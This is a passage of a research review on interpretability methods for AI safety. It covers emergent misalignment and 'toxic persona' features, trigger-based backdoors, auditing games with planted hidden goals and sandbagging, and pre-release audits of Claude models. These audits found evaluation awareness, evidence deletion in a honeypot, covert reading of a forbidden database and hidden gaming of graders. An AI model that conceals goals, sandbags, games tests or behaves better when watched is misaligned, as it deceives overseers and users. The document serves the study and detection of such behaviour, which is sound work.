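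When models are trained separately, the algorithm for a task seems to carry over from one to another better than its location does. Curt Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for simple tasks through the training of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The attention heads involved sometimes changed, while the algorithm stayed much the same. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of a model that differed only in their random starting weights, and found counterparts in the other copies for just 1 to 5% of neurons. A researcher who knows the algorithm in one model therefore has a good hypothesis to test in the next, but has to look for the parts again. For rhyming, even the algorithm did not carry over to most of the open models that researchers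 tested.

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models doing harmless tasks. It is unknown whether a mechanism for deception would keep the same form from one commercial model to the next. The change that Lindsey describes in written reasoning is a bad sign, since a method of oversight became less reliable within a single generation. Outside researchers are also working on older models than they might think. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when one includes the company's unreleased internal models.

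Methods may carry over to new cases even when findings do not, and recent work in gene editing is encouraging. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a rare and often fatal liver disorder by correcting his particular mutation, using a treatment they had designed, tested and made in about six months. They could work that fast because other people had spent decades developing the tools, and because they could test the edit on cells and animals first. Interpretability researchers can already reuse their software on a new model in much less than six months, but they have less evidence about whether a tool that found the problem in the last model would find a different one in the next.

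## A harmful change of character traced to a few internal directions

In February 2025, Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues reported an accidental discovery that language models trained to write insecure code also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call a model misaligned when its behaviour conflicts with what people want from it, so the team named the effect *emergent misalignment*. Four months later, OpenAI traced much of it to a few directions in a model's activations. Other researchers have since studied the effect at several levels, from single attention heads to overall behaviour, which makes it a good case for judging what kind of partial knowledge is useful.

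### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models, that is, trained finished models further on a small set of examples. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw without warning about it. The main model was GPT-4o, which powered most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

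GPT-4o learned to write insecure code. But when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tried ordinary questions. When they asked what to do about a tiresome husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The lower figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers fixed the larger set in advance but picked the eight questions afterwards, for their interesting answers.

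The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the control experiments. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers stayed normal. So did a model trained on the same insecure answers when users had asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It seemed to matter that the users had not asked for insecure code.

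The model refused to provide a recipe for napalm, and it refused harmful requests much more often than models that researchers had trained to comply with them. Yet it behaved worse than those models on innocent questions, so it had not simply lost its inhibitions. The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. These models were misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the problem.

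### The features that changed

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the effect extends beyond code to bad advice about health, law or personal finance. After GPT-4o was trained to give bad advice about car maintenance, it suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

The researchers then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle of the model. They ran 44 test questions through both versions and calculated for each feature

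change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

The researchers took the 1,000 features that had increased most and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. They kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

In ordinary web text, the feature with the most control, which Wang and colleagues named "toxic persona", responds to the words of morally dubious characters such as war criminals and fictional villains. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long satirical passages of terrible advice. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, and suppressing it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that suppression worked almost completely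 on the model trained on insecure code, but less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. It also calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" because the answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the many kinds of character a language model learns to imitate from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, including the imitation of a character who would give it. Such a character also does many other bad things, so the model's behaviour becomes worse in general. This would fit the control experiment with educational requests, since a helpful teacher might well write flawed code for a class.

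A reasoning model also became broadly misaligned when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward it for bad answers, without showing it any examples. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, so the model was probably drawing on something it had already learned. In its written reasoning, it occasionally mentioned having a "bad boy persona".

OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features that had weakened most and found that several of them related to answering questions and giving advice. The one that had weakened most is strongly active at the start of the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models and left their answers coherent. But suppressing such features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. They seem to protect against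 the toxic persona, whereas the toxic persona feature actively produces the bad behaviour.

### Starting from a named trait

Wang and colleagues searched a large collection of features and then worked out what the important ones stood for. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) worked in the opposite direction. The researchers chose a trait, such as evil, flattery or a tendency to make things up, and looked for a direction in the activations that matched it:

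v = average activation when the model shows the trait − average activation when it does not

The result, v, is called a persona vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to games about sharing and cooperation, shows its two uses. To monitor a trait, researchers measure how far the current activation a points along v, which is the product a · v. To steer the model, they replace a with

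a + βv

where a positive β strengthens the trait and a negative β suppresses it. Researchers have also used persona vectors to limit changes in a model's character during training, as *VSPO* (2026) notes. It warns that the effects of steering depend heavily on how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how hard they push, and that steering one trait can disturb others.

Autoencoders scored highly even on networks with random weights, so a method like this needs a comparison with random directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) made this comparison at several stages of a model's training and found that persona vectors changed the trait 3 to 10 times as much as random directions of the same strength.

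The method can also miss a direction that exists. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a case in which the standard procedure failed to extract a direction, but researchers recovered it using a vector from a related version of the model.

### Early warnings and quick cures

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions to see how early the toxic persona feature could reveal misalignment. Their behavioural tests detected misalignment once about 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples, when the models still scored zero for misalignment.

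High activity in the toxic persona feature was also a warning sign of a different problem. The researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating in programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. The model scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but the feature was more active than in a model trained on honest examples. Further tests showed that the cheating model was more likely to pretend it had used tools it did not have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

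An internal measurement detected something that one behavioural test had missed, which is what defenders of interpretability hope for. But other behavioural tests did reveal the deception, and the researchers knew which feature to watch because they had already studied models that were openly malicious. They also ranked features without the test questions, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features still ranked in the top 100 of 2.1 million, so a person reading a hundred labels might have noticed them. Wang and colleagues don't know whether they could have identified the harmful ones by experiment without knowing what harm to look for.

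A warning may even be possible before fine-tuning starts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards.

Correcting the misaligned GPT-4o took surprisingly little data. Retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code, a fiftieth of the number that had made it misaligned, reduced its misaligned answers to almost zero. A similar amount of correct health advice left only 0.5% of answers misaligned, although it had nothing to do with code. By the end of the retraining, however, the model retrained on health advice wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on another subject may therefore keep the bad behavior from spreading beyond code without stopping the model from writing insecure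 code.

### What later researchers found

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice made all four misaligned, and features for sarcasm, manipulation and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) became more active. Strengthening one of the features that had changed most in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening random features from the same group almost never had such an effect.

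Vetter and colleagues also found that the features whose activity had risen most were not the ones with the most control over behaviour. A large change is a reason to test a feature, but it does not show that the feature has much control over behaviour, as with the heart patients' premature beats.

The effect is less general than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of their training runs. Vetter and colleagues' success with much smaller models suggests that bad advice is a stronger trigger than bad code, as Wang and colleagues had also found. The models that became misaligned did so only after learning, on average, 93% of the coding task. Stopping training early would usually have prevented the misalignment, but a developer has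 to be monitoring for it to know when to stop.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, cast doubt on the quick recovery. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and more risky advice did not bring the misalignment back. Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They did not test GPT-4o or its secure-code examples, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but someone should repeat OpenAI's experiment with answers of equal length.

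Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models after fine-tuning on 13 datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could behave badly in very different ways, which the overall rate doesn't show. "Toxic persona" is therefore a useful name for one direction, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

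### Which level should researchers study?

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI researchers should start with the properties of the whole system and work down, as they say biologists and meteorologists do. They recommend *representation engineering*, in which researchers treat patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic unit and try to measure and change them directly. They say it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack. They also argue that individual parts must be less informative than the way they are organised, because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. That argument is weak because other layers can compensate for a missing one, which is known as the Hydra effect.

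This case supports their general recommendation. Researchers didn't need a circuit to discover that one direction could make GPT-4o malicious, or to get a warning from that direction. Wang and colleagues report that Anna Soligo and her colleagues found a similar direction by taking the difference between the average activations for aligned and misaligned answers. Adding the direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them less misaligned.

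But Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the tool whose disappointing results Hendrycks and Hiscott cite against mechanistic interpretability. They say it let them progress faster than simpler representation engineering had, though this is their own impression and they give no measurements. The autoencoder was most clearly useful for finding features to test. A researcher might think to build a vector for evil, but would be less likely to build one for sarcasm or for the tone of a consumer guide. The feature that restored good behaviour in every misaligned model responds to text with a consumer guide's tone.

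This supports the argument Lindsey and colleagues made for their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, that examining a model with few assumptions produces hypotheses nobody would have guessed. But it supports that argument only for features, because OpenAI did not trace how they interact. Researchers who start from a named trait may get only part of what they want. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered a misaligned 70-billion-parameter Llama model towards honesty. The model became more honest on a standard test than it had been before the bad training, but its rate of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the steering method.

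Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied individual attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on different kinds of harmful advice. In each copy they found the five heads that did most to push activations towards misalignment, and three were the same in all three copies. They then replaced the output of the five heads with what the original model would have produced, and compared the effect with that of replacing random heads from the same layers.

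| Harmful advice about | Misaligned answers, no change | Five chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five heads out of several hundred clearly account for much of the effect, though the experiment used only nine prompts. This result is a good start on explaining the mechanism. As a treatment, it has no obvious advantage over steering, since much of the misalignment remained.

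Some researchers would rather look for general laws than for features or circuits. *Interpretability Through Two Lenses* takes thermodynamics as its model. Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following any of its molecules, and the hope is that a comparable principle holds across language models. The essay cites evidence that different networks follow similar paths during training and develop similar representations. A persona direction is a little like a temperature, since it reduces thousands of activations to one number that partly describes the model's overall behaviour.

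A commenter on the essay objected that dangerous failures may be narrow. If a single rhyming sentence can get round a model's restrictions, a quantity averaged over the whole model will not show it. The same problem arises with the models that misbehaved only after a trigger, since averages over ordinary prompts could easily look normal. Domingues and colleagues' results also suggest that one number may not be enough to describe misalignment. The essay concedes that the physical approach may not lead directly to practical measures, and so far the useful interventions on emergent misalignment have come from particular features and directions.

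In this case the middle level was the most useful for safety, just as knowledge of the spleen, not of the mutation, first helped children with sickle cell disease. But imatinib came from studying a single enzyme, so Hendrycks and Hiscott's account of biologists starting from the top describes only some of biology's successes. The best level depends on where researchers can intervene, and they often learn this only by trying several levels.

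### What is still unexplained

Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues list three kinds of explanation: that fine-tuning strengthens a persona, that the model infers the intention implied by the examples, and that the cause lies in the training process itself. Each rests on experiments with different models and data, so nobody has yet properly compared them. They may also overlap. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an argument that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution for a network than behaving badly in one area, and fits the training examples better. That could explain why training would strengthen a persona when a narrower change would be enough.

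The persona account also has a gap. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Training on more of this text did not reliably bring out the bad behaviour, though it might be expected to if the features come from such text. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did change the models' behaviour. The format or the wording must matter, but nobody knows why.

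It is also unclear how the features produce particular kinds of bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that strengthening a single feature in the original model never quite reproduced the behaviour of any of their misaligned models. They thought that explaining this might require studying circuits.

That missing explanation could matter for safety, because a treatment can hide the problem. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which treated models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in certain contexts. Nobody has shown that a low reading on the toxic persona feature is as reassuring as a low mRNA reading in a leukaemia patient.

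## Finding a goal that was planted in a model

The models that learned from bad code and bad advice gave openly malicious answers, so nobody had to look inside them to see that something was wrong. A concealed goal is a harder test. Researchers have planted such goals in models, in exercises called auditing games, to find out whether their tools could detect them. The organisers know what they planted, so they can measure sensitivity directly by counting how often the searchers find it.

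### A model trained to please its grader

Developers improve a chatbot partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. People can't grade millions of answers, so a second network, called a reward model, predicts the grade a person would give. Reward models make mistakes. If one gives high marks to any recipe containing chocolate, a chatbot trained on its grades may start putting chocolate in every recipe.

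In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the general aim of exploiting such mistakes. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that found 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, like the one for chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as a bias against telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and not to reveal why.

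Marks and colleagues held back the other five biases as a check. The model began to show these too, which would not be expected if it had learned only the 47 habits. It also exploited new biases when the prompt described them. The researchers concluded that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models.

Four teams then looked for worrying behaviour in the model and for its cause, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

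The fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result doesn't show that access to the weights alone made the difference. The winning teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also tried to provoke revealing answers and searched the training data.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes later experiments in which AI agents played the same game. It reports that interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were the key to winning. The agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same text as the model, but they failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. The autoencoder therefore seems to have worked largely as an index to the training data. Such an index is useful, but it would not help with a goal that no particular document describes.

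### A feature active in every conversation

Anthropic's interpretability researchers studied the same model in one of their ten Haiku case studies. They already knew the goal, so they were explaining it rather than searching for it. Their transcoder had 10 million features and was trained on text that included the invented study but no conversations between users and an assistant.

In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only on passages about the study or the biases it listed. The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and statements, formatted as dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one of the same sentences, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the biases concerned poems. Five related features were also much more active in dialogues, though one of the five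 was active in only 19% of the dialogues. Knowledge of the biases had apparently become part of how the model plays the assistant, whatever the topic.

The researchers then suppressed these features and looked at several biased behaviours.

| Biased behaviour | Did training reward it directly? | Normal model | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a rhyme about the poem it has just written | No | about 48% | about 12% |
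| Telling the user to call the emergency services, after a list of law schools | No | 42% | 6% |
| Urging the user to vote, after the same list | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for a soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

The attribution graph for the soup was more complicated than the result suggests. The bias features contributed only weakly to "chocolate". Most of the support came from features for things like herbs, which promoted the word directly and are also active in recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate.

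This is probably because training had rewarded the model for mentioning chocolate in recipes. A behaviour that is repeatedly rewarded can become a habit that no longer depends on knowledge of what reward models score highly. The extra rhymes had never been rewarded, so the model presumably relied on its general strategy alone to produce them. Direct training does not always create such a strong habit, since the advice to vote disappeared completely.

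Suppressing the bias features changed the answer about soup but left the stronger pathway intact. Haiku similarly has a direct pathway from Dallas to Austin as well as one through Texas. A developer who suppressed the features behind a hidden goal might therefore leave some of the bad behaviour in place.

A goal that is active in every conversation is one of the easiest to find, because researchers can compare dialogues with other text and see which features change. The researchers left open whether their method could find a subtler goal that no specific training document describes.

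### AI agents play the same game

Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. On its own, the agent won this game 13% of the time. It often stuck to an early hypothesis. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, and warns that the results may not be representative.

Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations with test models and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review many transcripts. A third agent wrote behavioural tests for a problem researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the problem from models without it, and most of its failures involved subtle or rare behaviours.

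Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) reported a harder version of the original game, in which the agents could not see the training data. It introduced a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a short description in English, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool, agents found the hidden goal in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without it, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

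In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations and found references to known biases of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias. Agents with the new tool therefore found a motive in the activations without first finding the documents that caused it, which is much closer to what defenders of interpretability need.

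Earlier work, however, helped the researchers choose which layer of the network to train the tool on. They chose one just before the middle, where the Haiku study had located a bias feature. When they used a later layer, the descriptions often mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. The tool also did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd behaviours. It mainly helped them connect the behaviours they had already seen to a single motive.

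Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the way the tool is trained, because a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model. In the game, researchers could compare the descriptions with the goal they had planted, but in a commercial model they have no known goal to compare them with. The objection is a good reason not to treat a description as proof of a model's goal. It matters less if auditors use the description as a lead and then test it in some other way, as Anthropic says it tries to do.

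### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

A tool that finds one hidden goal may fail to find another. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training, one more effective than the other, to make the models conceal it. This produced 56 models. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

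The agent won 35.5% of the time using only ordinary chat. The most useful addition was a second model that wrote many varied prompts and collected the replies. This raised the win rate to 58.0% without access to the target's activations.

Tools that used the activations were less helpful. On the 14 models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best prompting tool. On the models with more effective concealment, the agent's success rate was nearly four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone. Steering the target towards honesty hurt the agent's performance most, partly because steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent wasted time investigating.

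Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they helped with a model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chat and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features for regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two of the prompting tools.

Sometimes the agent had the evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think checking a hypothesis is easy but coming up with the right one is hard. Anthropic's researchers had said the same of their work on Haiku, but here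 the agent had a relevant feature and still did not come up with the right hypothesis.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that prompting worked better than tools that read the activations. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. They used a smaller model as the auditor and told it what kind of secret to look for. The activation tools usually improved the auditor's guesses, but mostly did not help when applied to the original model, which had not learned the secret. The best prompting methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the three settings.

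Cywiński and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference. When someone asks for the secret directly, the model can refuse without using the secret, so there may be no sign of it in the activations. Reading activations reveals only what the model is computing on the prompts the auditor chose, so it would also miss a dangerous goal that stayed dormant throughout the audit.

The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to interpretability. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 models displayed their planted behaviour in scenarios meant to elicit it. They needed this check to know that the planting had worked, but it also means that the right prompts will reveal each behaviour. Interpretability would be most valuable for problems that appear only on prompts no tester would think of, and these are hard to include in a benchmark.

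### When the auditors lost

Every model in the games so far had something wrong with it, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also included normal models. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. If a model did this on a test of dangerous skills, its developer might release it with too few safeguards.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using deception probes. They caught one of the sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged the three that weren't sandbagging. They then had another 80 person-hours, during which they could also retrain the models, and ended with two of the five classified correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

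The probes did better than the transcripts. They correctly indicated deception across many tests on one of the sandbagging models. But they also gave false alarms on models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors struggled to tell which readings to trust.

Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use retraining to remove possible sandbagging, even though they can't reliably detect it.

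This game exposed a limit of the one that Marks and colleagues ran, which included no model without a planted goal and so could not measure false alarms. Auditors who flagged every model would have perfect sensitivity, but their verdicts would be useless for telling which models had a planted goal.

Anthropic's own auditors did much better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two others without that training. A researcher working with an automated agent correctly sorted all five within two hours by studying their behaviour, without examining activations.

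The agent's summary and scores clearly identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had produced about 2,100 conversations across the models and usually flagged the incriminating ones correctly, but when it combined the results, many milder oddities obscured this evidence. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result shows that Anthropic's audit can catch open sabotage, but not whether it can catch concealed sabotage.

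### How a planted goal differs from a real one

Laboratories often check a blood test by adding a known amount of a substance to a sample and seeing whether the test detects it. Auditing games check audits in a similar way, by planting a known goal in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. Case studies can't replace these games, because finding one mechanism doesn't show how often researchers would miss another.

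The original game gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. Even if all four teams had had the same access, three wins out of four would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99% (95% confidence interval). AI agents allow much more precise estimates. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each of the 56 models, or 896 attempts for each set of tools.

A precise figure for one set of models may be wrong for another. In *AuditBench*, the agent's average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers planted and concealed the behaviour. Researchers call a model with a planted problem a *model organism*, after the flies and mice that biologists study. According to the subtitle of *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), how interpretable these models are "strongly depends on training methodology".

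Audit results also depend on which bias is planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use, and an auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent had no internal access, its success had a correlation of 0.79 with how often a model mentioned its bias. Some of the variation in these results therefore reflects how often the models mention their biases rather than how good the auditing tools are.

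A laboratory can test its method by adding to a sample the same molecule it expects to find in patients, but nobody knows whether a planted goal resembles one that would arise by accident. A planted goal may be easier to find, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave obvious traces. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an early version of their experiment, in which they trained two of the three kinds of model only on examples about the secret. The activations were so biased towards the secret that internal tools looked unrealistically effective on one of the two. To correct this, the researchers added ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

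A planted problem may also be harder to find than a real one. Taylor and colleagues note that their organisers trained models directly to sandbag, as a malicious developer might, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. Auditors' success rate in a game could therefore be higher or lower than their success rate with a real problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also states that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours would help as much with natural ones.

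In most of these games, the players also know that there is something to find, so they have a reason to keep looking after their first ideas fail. An auditor of a new commercial model may reasonably give up at that point, because there may be nothing to find.

Even players who know a problem exists can look in the wrong place. In the 2026 version of the original game, some agents had all the training data, while others had only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents. The agents with less data won more often. Those with all of it tended to assume the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

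## Internal checks of frontier models before release

When a company examines a new model before release, nobody can tell the auditors afterwards what they missed, because no problem was planted for them to find. Companies describe these examinations in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks that they publish with it. Interpretability could help by detecting a problem nobody suspected, explaining one people had already seen, or checking a suspicion that behavioural tests could not settle. So far it has been most useful for checking suspicions.

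### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

As far as Anthropic knew, its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025 was the first examination of a leading model's internals before release. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* explains that the main concern became *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. As training went on, the model remarked more and more often that a scenario looked like a test, and models rarely do anything harmful after saying so. Testers can discard conversations with such remarks. But if the model also recognises some tests without saying so, and behaves better in them, the remaining results will still make it look safer than it is with real users.

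The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and used it to compare an early version of the assistant with the finished one. The features that had strengthened most on honeypots, which are tests that tempt a model to misbehave, included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For one set of honeypots, the researchers measured the features on the prompts alone, so the increase could not have come from the model's remarks about being tested. Little had changed on ordinary documents.

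They also exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier model, Sonnet 4, by adjusting the score of each possible next token:

exaggerated score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α to 1 doubles the gap between the two models. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in one scenario where Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned one. Sonnet 4.5's scores therefore seem to contain signs of test recognition that do not always appear in its text.

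To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed 14 directions in the activations, one at a time. Ten were features, and the other four were derived from pairs of prompts, much as persona vectors are. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

| Test | How often the normal model mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, normal model | Misaligned actions, most harmful suppression |
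|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one honeypot, the model played an AI system that had been leaking a company's techniques to students and had a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refused. When researchers suppressed one direction in its activations, it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing the test had influenced the refusal, even though the model had not mentioned a test.

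Suppressing ten random features with the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so disturbing the network does not alone explain the misalignment. Other explanations are harder to rule out. A direction might represent good conduct as well as recognition of tests, although the paired prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour, and the suppression might have weakened the model's reasoning. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, produced without any suppression, the features for fake and fictional content only weakly predicted misalignment, so they explain a small part of the variation in ordinary runs.

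Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. Even with the most harmful suppression, Sonnet 4.5 took fewer misaligned actions than Sonnet 4, which scored about 11% on the honeypots and over 40% on the sabotage test. The comparison was strict on Sonnet 4.5, because the researchers suppressed nothing in Sonnet 4. But they tried only 14 directions, and others might have given worse results. They found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but warned that this did not rule out strategic deception. They recommended more realistic tests, and internal audits as a standard part of safety evaluation.

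This result was useful and would have been hard to get from behavioural testing. But the model's own remarks had already raised the suspicion, so the audit showed how much a known problem mattered rather than uncovering a new one.

The problem soon led Anthropic to withhold full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime, according to a passage from the model's card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had often identified these scenarios as tests. Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so, and no longer trusted the scores to represent its behaviour in real emergencies.

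### Recognition that stays out of the text

Anthropic used similar methods on Claude Mythos Preview. As Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, it searched the model's activations for signs that the model recognized a test without saying so, and then suppressed that recognition. remio's company blog reports that these signs appeared in 29% of sessions, and that the model never mentioned a test in most of those sessions.

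The same blog describes a numerical task in which Mythos Preview read an off-limits database that contained the answer. The model did not disclose this, and gave its estimate with a confidence interval that was narrow but not suspiciously so. A tool that translates activations into English described the model as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". A log of the model's actions would have shown the forbidden access. The translation added a possible motive, which is useful if accurate, but such translations can also contain fabrications.

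In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with a shared system card. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the card, about 24% of training episodes in coding exercises with easily exploited grading contained hidden signs that the model was treating its work as graded, and in 6% it was actively exploiting the grading. The model almost never mentioned this. The effect was mostly on presentation, such as more hedging and displays of openness, rather than on the code.

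Of these findings, the one about awareness of grading comes closest to the detection of an unknown problem, because it was visible only through interpretability tools. But Anthropic's researchers had a good idea of what to look for, because they had been looking for the closely related awareness of tests since Sonnet 4.5.

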